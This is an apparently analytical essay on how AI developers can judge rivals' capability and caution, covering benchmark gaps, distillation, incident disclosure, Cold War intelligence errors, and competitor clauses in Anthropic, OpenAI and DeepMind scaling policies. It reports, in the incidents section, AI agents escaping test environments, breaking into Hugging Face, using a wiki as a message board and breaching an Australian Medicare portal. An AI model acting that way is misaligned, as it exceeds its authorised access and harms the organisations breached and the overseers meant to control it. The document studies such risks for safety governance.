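StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's November estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That estimate sets a ceiling, so it is compatible with nearly everything in the table, and a company can't use it to determine whether it has two months or ten. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with an American one, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index.

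A conditional plan should use the measurement closest to the danger it is meant to prevent. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index but scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, where leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests gave each model a known software flaw and measured whether it could build a complete attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

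That reassuring result was soon out of date. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three simulated networks that the British institute uses to test hacking. Scaling01 had forecast that Moonshot would match the earlier Mythos Preview in late December. That forecast was about general ability rather than hacking, but a developer whose plan depended on a rival's hacking ability would have had less time than it suggested.

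### What the measurements miss

All of these comparisons start from a model's public release. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, so outsiders measuring from the announcement underestimated Anthropic's lead by at least six weeks. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models in July. A rival could also hold back its best model, and a developer that compared its own unreleased model with the rival's released one would then overestimate its lead.

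Staff inside a company may see progress before it produces a better model. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI gives the example of teams finding ways to get much more capability from the same computing power. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has privately seen anything that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence does, but says that, as an outsider, he lacks full information.

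Companies can report the tests on which their models look best, or train for those tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model seemed about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it resembled one released eight months earlier. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones that no company could have trained on. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, including 24 for vision or working as an agent, but none for hacking or other safety-relevant abilities. On a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older.

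Distillation makes a rival's progress hard to interpret. Anthropic describes Chinese companies creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken this way. Scaling01 accepts that distillation happens but says no outsider knows how much it helps. It also notes that even without distillation, catching up is easier than leading, because the leaders have shown what works.

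tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important quantity is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, data and researchers, from those it derives from the United States. The larger the derived share, the longer the leader can pause.

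A natural experiment may help show how large that share is. American companies have recently made distillation harder, and Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. If they keep falling behind, that would be some evidence that they depended on distillation. But export controls are also constraining them, as Ahmed reports, so a growing gap would not show which measure had worked.

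Benchmarks would reveal a theft only after the thief released something. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets.

A rival can also speed up once AI does much of its research. Amodei thinks this began across the industry around the summer of 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year. If a rival six months behind doubles its speed while the leader's stays the same, it gains a month on the leader every month and catches up in six. A leader that takes three months to notice will have lost half its lead by then.

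The doubling also changes how to read a lag in months. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models in 2026. Gaining eight points would take seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, but Epoch AI measured a lag of only four months, presumably because the leaders were improving faster than their old trend. A shorter lag may therefore mean that everyone is improving faster, rather than that the laggard has come closer in ability.

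### Signs of caution

The most accessible evidence of a company's caution is what it publishes about itself. In safety policies, a company states which protections it intends to use, and in risk reports it explains why it considers a particular model safe enough. Both are more informative than a general statement of concern because outsiders can compare them with what the company later does. But a company can revise a policy when it becomes inconvenient, and it decides what to leave out of a risk report. Anthropic, for example, published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form.

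Outside graders try to make these documents comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on preparing for AI that might escape human control.

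The leading American companies earned better overall grades than the rest, but a conditional plan to prevent catastrophe depends most on the category in which every company scored badly. Companies also score higher for disclosing more, so a careless company with a good policy team could outscore a careful one that published little.

Anthropic uses similar evidence to argue that Chinese companies are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

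Anyone can repeat the CAISI test, which makes it more reliable than a company's description of its own standards. But it measures protection against criminals, not whether the company would delay a model that seemed to be deceiving its developers. The publication count doesn't show whether a company did no tests or kept them private.

Actions are better evidence of caution when a careless company would not take them. Delaying a profitable model costs money, so Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is stronger evidence than its essays, provided the delay is real. An observer also has to weigh the delay against everything else the company is doing. If Anthropic worked twice as fast as last year but stopped entirely for six weeks of the next twelve months, it would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress.

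OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months. Cancelling a release over safety concerns suggests caution. But some of the pauses came after OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, so they are also evidence that its earlier precautions were inadequate. To predict OpenAI's next decision, a rival would need to know whether the company stopped by choice or because its systems had become unusable.

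### Incidents and how late outsiders hear of them

Incident reports describe what happened rather than what a company intended. Parrack lists several incidents from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a New South Wales parks app. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved.

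Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would be misleading, because that number equals the incidents that occurred multiplied by the share the company detected and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 90 percent of them and reports all of those, for a total of 18. Another has 60, detects 30 percent and reports half of those, for a total of 9. The second company looks twice as careful as the first, although it has had three times as many incidents.

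Delays in disclosure are somewhat more informative. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a non-public portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government was the victim and had every right to be told, so a competitor would usually have learned even later.

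A three-month delay may mean that OpenAI did not notice the breach, was slow to understand it, or chose not to report it. All three count against its safety practices. The delay also means that public incident reports show a rival with a conditional plan only what the company was like three months earlier. If the rival's lead is four months, such reports arrive too late for it to start preparing a response.

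### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have misjudged rivals even though they have much better intelligence services than AI companies do. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. That fear helped launch the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

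Germany's wartime nuclear project had a budget of about 8 million reichsmarks, roughly $2 million. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial programme, and their physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, left around the end of the year. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

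Starting the Manhattan Project was defensible given what the Americans knew, because letting Hitler get the bomb first would have been far worse than wasting money. But they had no rule for what to do if the threat proved false. By the time the evidence arrived, the project had become hard to stop and the government had found other reasons to finish it. A developer that speeds up because of a rival should decide at the same time what evidence would make it slow down again.

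The "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. That December, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype intercontinental missiles within about 18 months. By August 1958, the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

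In 1960 the United States began photographing Soviet territory from satellites. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the number of operational missiles at about four. Many readers had mistaken the earlier estimates of what Soviet factories could produce for predictions of what they would produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting about his missiles. The Kennedy administration still went on to plan a force of around 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

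Analysts of AI can make the same mistake by assuming that a rival will use all its chips to train the strongest possible model. They may also take a rival's announcements at face value. Moonshot and DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and they had as much reason as Khrushchev to appear close to their competitors.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949 the US Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier, with help from stolen American designs. An estimate of what a rival can do alone can be badly wrong if the rival steals designs, so a developer with poor security should not rely on a comfortable lead, however well it has measured its rival's models.

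### Who gains from a frightening rival

During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, tended to give higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. Its officers could have reached those estimates without lying, by choosing the more alarming reading of ambiguous evidence.

An AI developer that wants to race has a similar incentive to exaggerate how close and careless its rivals are, because going ahead then looks responsible and the developer avoids giving up revenue or prestige. Small exaggerations can be enough to change the decision. Suppose a developer's system carries a 20 percent risk now and would carry 10 percent after a delay, while a rival has a 30 percent chance of arriving first with a system that carries a 30 percent risk. By the formula for action and inaction risk, waiting carries a 16 percent risk, so it is safer than going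 ahead. If the developer puts the rival's chance of arriving first at 45 percent, or the risk from the rival's system at 40 percent, waiting appears to carry a 19 percent risk and still looks safer. If it makes both errors, waiting appears to carry a 23.5 percent risk, so the developer goes ahead.

Because published figures vary, a manager who wants to hurry can cite the 1.5-month lag on one index and ignore the five-month lag on the other. A developer may also judge itself too favorably. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that Amodei believes the risk of catastrophe would be very low, perhaps under 1 percent, if Anthropic reached superintelligence first with him in charge, though Amodei has not said this.

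Public accounts of the gap between the United States and China often suit the people giving them. According to NIST, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's policies when he announced that "American AI dominates". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July 2026 while warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. China Daily, a state newspaper, said the gap was the smallest on record. Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials who call export controls futile are trying to influence American policy, and readers should discount Anthropic's own assessments for the same reason.

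None of this shows the claims are false. Anthropic could be right about distillation and also benefit from the policies it wants. A developer can reduce the bias in its own assessments if, before the next models appear, it names the index it will use, as CAISI did with its benchmarks. It can also assign people whose budget doesn't depend on the answer to estimate rivals' progress.

### What verification could add

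Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposes that they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They could see an unreleased model or confirm that a training run had stopped, which benchmarks and published policies don't show. Anthropic has committed to the arrangement, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work there. He adds that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

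A company's own evaluators give it no information about its rivals. Anthropic's commitment helps OpenAI and Google judge Anthropic's caution, but Anthropic learns about theirs only if they make the same commitment. Companies would also want to protect trade secrets, so evaluators could report simple findings, such as whether a model had passed an agreed threshold or whether a pause was genuine, without revealing how the company trained the model. The public would have to trust the evaluators, who might lose access if they were too critical.

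Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervision has a mixed record. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unaddressed warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. They had seen many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time. An evaluator may likewise give accurate information that nobody acts on, unless a government or a conditional plan attaches consequences to it.

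Evaluators from METR or a similar organisation are unlikely to be allowed to work inside DeepSeek soon, so verification between governments has to begin with less intrusive measures. Amodei mentions that the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could shorten delays like the one in Australia, but each government would still decide what to report. Inspections of data centres would reveal more, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. However, reliable information may also make rivals race harder by showing them exactly how close they are.

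### Which signals justify a switch

A developer that switches to a quick fallback gives up assurance it can't easily recover, so switching requires stronger evidence than preparing the fallback does. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the errors described above.

| Signal | How it can mislead | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's own benchmark results | The rival chose the tests | Running independent tests |
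| Independent tests, including private ones | They miss unreleased models and go out of date within months | Preparing another plan; switching if the result is recent and covers the dangerous capability |
| Estimates of computing power | They miss hidden chips and don't show how the rival uses the rest | Long-term planning |
| Safety policies and outside ratings | They reward disclosure and good writing | Choosing which companies to watch |
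| Incident reports | They arrive late, and honest companies report more | Asking questions and preparing another plan |
| Costly delays | The company may have had to stop anyway | Offering to slow down together |
| Findings from embedded evaluators | They depend on access and independence | Switching, if the evaluators can check the specific trigger |

Weak signals can add up if they are independent. In the example with a thorough plan and a quick one, a warning from a signal that is right 65 percent of the time put the chance of a careless rival at 55 percent, below the 60 percent needed to justify the quick plan. A second such warning from an unrelated source would raise the chance to about 70 percent, which is above that threshold.

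Two newspaper articles based on the same leaked memo would leave it at 55 percent, as would two benchmark indices that use mostly the same tests. Before counting a second warning, the developer should check that the two sources could have disagreed.

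## If-then commitments and clauses about competitors

A company can decide which signals would justify changing its plan and still find reasons to ignore them when they appear. Announcing the signals and the planned response beforehand makes ignoring them more embarrassing. AI companies have published many such commitments, but most concern the company's own models, and only a few depend on what competitors do.

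### From a capability to a delay

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is an AI that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which could let many more people make such weapons.

The commitment starts with a capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

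Testers then have to find out whether a model has this ability. In the ideal experiment, determined people with no relevant training would try to build and release such a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can give participants laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model and advise participants by text, which shows where novices get stuck and supplies questions for a quicker test. Most tests are simpler and consist only of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide someone through the whole process, so testers need a harder test.

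If the model has the capability, the company must offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice, and must store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

A company that can't provide both protections should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it has to stop training when tests suggest the tripwire is close, because by the time a model clearly has the capability, the company is already storing it. If the company expects to reach the tripwire in four months and needs seven months to prepare the protections, it has to delay by three months or prepare faster. Karnofsky hoped such deadlines would make companies plan their safety work early, and Anthropic has said its own deadline forced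 several teams to hire much faster.

A test of the company's own model triggers each commitment. The company owes the same protections no matter how far behind its nearest rival is or how careful that rival is.

Anthropic's experience with a similar commitment shows how hard it can be to tell whether even this trigger has been met. In May 2025 the company switched on its protections against weapons advice because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. A company waiting for proof would not have acted in that time. Anthropic acted on doubt, but a company that does so takes on the burden of the protections without being able to convince its competitors to do the same.

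### Regulation and escape clauses

Karnofsky meant voluntary commitments to be a prototype for regulation. Companies would try out tests and protections, and governments could later require the ones that worked. He also saw if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive, since the doubters would expect the commitments to require little more than testing. Vitalik Buterin's proposed bargain over a slowdown relies on the same difference in expectations.

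Karnofsky foresaw that responsible companies might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested that early, voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a noncompliant developer was close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and worked with him on the idea, wanted any company using such a clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. That declaration would alert governments and give them a reason to step in.

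In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. They also credit these frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky thinks lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

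### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those protections in time. The only exception about competitors was for an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions.

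Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. As Williams and Freund point out, this allowance made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. But it appeared in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

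Anthropic removed that wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such AI make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's plan for itself includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work that AI checks for trouble, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Completing everything on its own list would not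 guarantee that a hostile state couldn't steal its models.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one responsible developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the formula for action and inaction risk, a long pause moves *r*, the chance that a rival arrives first, towards 1, so the risk of waiting approaches the risk from the rival's system. This is a good argument against a long pause when the rival is careless, but it is much weaker against a short delay, or when the nearest rivals are about as safe as Anthropic. The 2024 escape clause already let Anthropic respond to a careless rival, so the argument can't by itself explain why the company dropped the promise.

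Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a further explanation. The next levels in the old policy would probably have required security against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had reached one of them would therefore have greatly harmed the company, which gave staff a reason to conclude that the model hadn't.

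The tests left room for such a bias. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic may well have been right, but an outsider would have struggled to tell whether convenience had influenced its judgement.

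Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report published every three to six months. Karnofsky thinks companies respond better to ambitious goals they can reach than to standards they can't.

### The clauses in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes three commitments in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". This version took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page when the company last updated the page, on 2 December.

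Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can conclude this if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also do so if AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and at a doubled rate it would grow 81-fold.

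One clause applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then be able to argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The duty to delay can therefore end before the company has made its models safe. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, loses a month of that lead every month it waits, and regards anything under three months as insignificant. It must wait for up to five months. If the safety work takes seven, the company can stop waiting two months before the work is finished.

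**Close competitors are careful.** This clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as best it can judge, and will delay if necessary. The condition is hard to meet because Anthropic needs evidence about every such competitor. If there are three, and Anthropic has an independent 50 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have evidence about all three only 12.5 percent of the time. Otherwise it will have no obligation under this clause, even if all three are careful.

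If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protection reduces an important risk significantly more than its own, and it could adopt that protection at a cost comparable to or lower than the competitor's, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay. This commitment applies whatever the capability of the models, and even if the protection is expensive.

The next table shows when the appendix requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model.

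| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Required response |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until its lead is insignificant |
| All the close ones have strong protections | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor is careless | No delay required |
| It lacks strong evidence either way | No delay required |

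The appendix has no rule for a close and careless rival, the case in which a developer most needs a plan. Anthropic could go ahead, slow down, or try to persuade the government to restrain both companies. This freedom has some value, because the right choice depends on how dangerous Anthropic's own system is and on whether the government would act. But the company would have to choose with its revenue at stake, which a rule fixed in advance is supposed to avoid.

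Other parts of the policy fill some of this gap by requiring Anthropic to explain its decisions. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that competitors would impose anyway, its risk report must compare its models and protections with theirs. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must therefore admit what it is doing, which is close to what METR wanted from anyone who used an escape clause.

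Anthropic can also be more cautious than the appendix requires, as it made explicit in April 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Its six-week delay to pretraining is another example.

### Whether the clauses apply now

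Anthropic may already have met the capability condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In an assessment published a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The commitment for a company in the lead covers models that Anthropic is about to develop, so it could apply before any released model qualifies.

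The condition about competitors is probably not met. OpenAI and Google are too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that neither will soon have a comparable model. Nor is there strong evidence that both have contained catastrophic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's poor grades for controlling advanced AI suggest that they haven't. If these judgements are right, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay, even though it has reached its most important threshold. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

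The threshold has proved hard to judge even with inside information. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, just under the factor of 2 that would meet that part of the test. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. If experts with access to the data can't settle whether a company has crossed it, competitors have little chance of doing so from outside.

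### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same if-then form. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI in 2024 rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each area of danger. It would deploy only models that rated medium or below once protections were in place, and would continue developing only those that rated high or below. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but left its staff to decide case by case which protections each level called for.

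Both companies included clauses about competitors in their 2025 versions. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might lower its protections if another developer produced a model with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

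Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. Google recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they would achieve much less if only some developers used them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later but specified some of the conditions.

When a competitor has weak protections, a company should be much slower to relax its own protections against losing control of its AI than its protections against misuse. If a terrorist can get weapons advice from the competitor's model, blocking the same advice in the company's model prevents fewer attacks. But a competitor's misaligned AI does not make the company's own misaligned AI any less dangerous. If each of two systems independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19 percent, and making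 one of them safe lowers it to 10 percent.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a very different provision. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to agreements with each project.

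This stop-and-assist clause covers a close and careful rival, and it would end the race between the two companies instead of matching their precautions. Like the group deployment agreement from Karnofsky's Magma exercise, it treats another careful company's success as good enough. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to help, and a company that believes itself the safest can always decide that nobody else qualifies. Two years is also a long time when the leading companies are only months apart. If all three expected AGI within two years, the clause would not settle which of them should stop.

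| Provision | Condition | Response | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent protections, or is about to | May lower its protections | Keeps them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all close rivals are careful | Delays until its own protections are good enough or its lead is gone | Need not delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has dangerous capabilities without comparable protections | May lower its protections, but not to the rival's level | Keeps them |
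| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt some of its own | Left open |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stops competing and assists | Keeps competing |

The most important part of these rules is what a company does when evidence about competitors is unclear, because that evidence is usually poor. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's default changed. The company used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same protections if the company had perfect information, but when information is poor, only the old rule keeps it cautious.

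The new rule also gives Anthropic less reason to investigate its competitors. It requires a delay only if Anthropic finds strong evidence of a lead or of careful rivals, so a company that looked less closely would have fewer duties. The old rule required Anthropic to find a careless rival before it could relax.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Many people had understood the original policy as a promise to stop if the danger became too great. Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. They also say that people made career decisions because of the policy. They argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite its commitment at any time.

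Karnofsky replies that such policies were meant to push companies to build protections and to prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, and that people should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to change a lot. He wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they think the company gave that impression and failed to correct it.

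The escape clause addresses only part of the complaint. It allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic removed the promise entirely instead of invoking the clause, while saying the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Karnofsky says waiting and then invoking the clause would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early because staff were planning their safety work around standards he thought they could not meet.

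Anthropic can still change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026, and three of them changed the definition of the automated research threshold. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were merely keeping overall progress from slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI research that keeps speeding itself up, which is a sensible aim. But the revision came a week before the date when METR thinks the company's models may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could make its promises easier to rely on by announcing any weakening several months before it takes effect.

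### Who decides whether a trigger has been met

The competitor clauses depend on "strong evidence", "clear evidence" and a "significant lead", but Anthropic gives no figures for any of them. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its best judgement. More precise promises are easier to check. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the deadline in its policy. Nobody could identify a similar lapse over a "significant lead", because Anthropic hasn't specified how large the lead must be.

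Karnofsky defends the clauses' vagueness. He regards them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the race, and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small. Critics wanted a stronger commitment, such as a promise to pause unless there was positive evidence that competitors were being reckless. He objects that Anthropic knows too little about competitors' unreleased models and protections, so this promise could force it into a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. His objection is reasonable for an open-ended pause but weaker for a short, fixed delay, which Anthropic could promise for any highly capable model without knowing anything about its competitors.

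Another criticism is that clauses about competitors only ever loosen a company's duties. This was true of Anthropic's 2024 footnote and is true of OpenAI's 2025 provision, but every clause in Anthropic's current appendix adds a duty. However, Anthropic added those duties after removing a larger one, so the appendix looks like an improvement over having no policy but a retreat from the promise it replaced.

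Anthropic also assesses itself, and Williams and Freund say that it will in effect be "grading its own homework". Its chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the company decides whether a model is highly capable. The second decision also affects outside review, which is compulsory only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk.

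Anthropic has added some checks since March 2026. The Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. METR's review is the most convincing evidence that these checks can work, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's most important threshold. But METR could examine only what Anthropic showed it, and Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Anthropic relied on such forecasts for its November determination.

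### What the promise was worth

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the new policy left its existing protections in place. On balance they think honesty about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They value the risk reports especially because they cover models the company uses only internally.

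They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since drafted legislation, which leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

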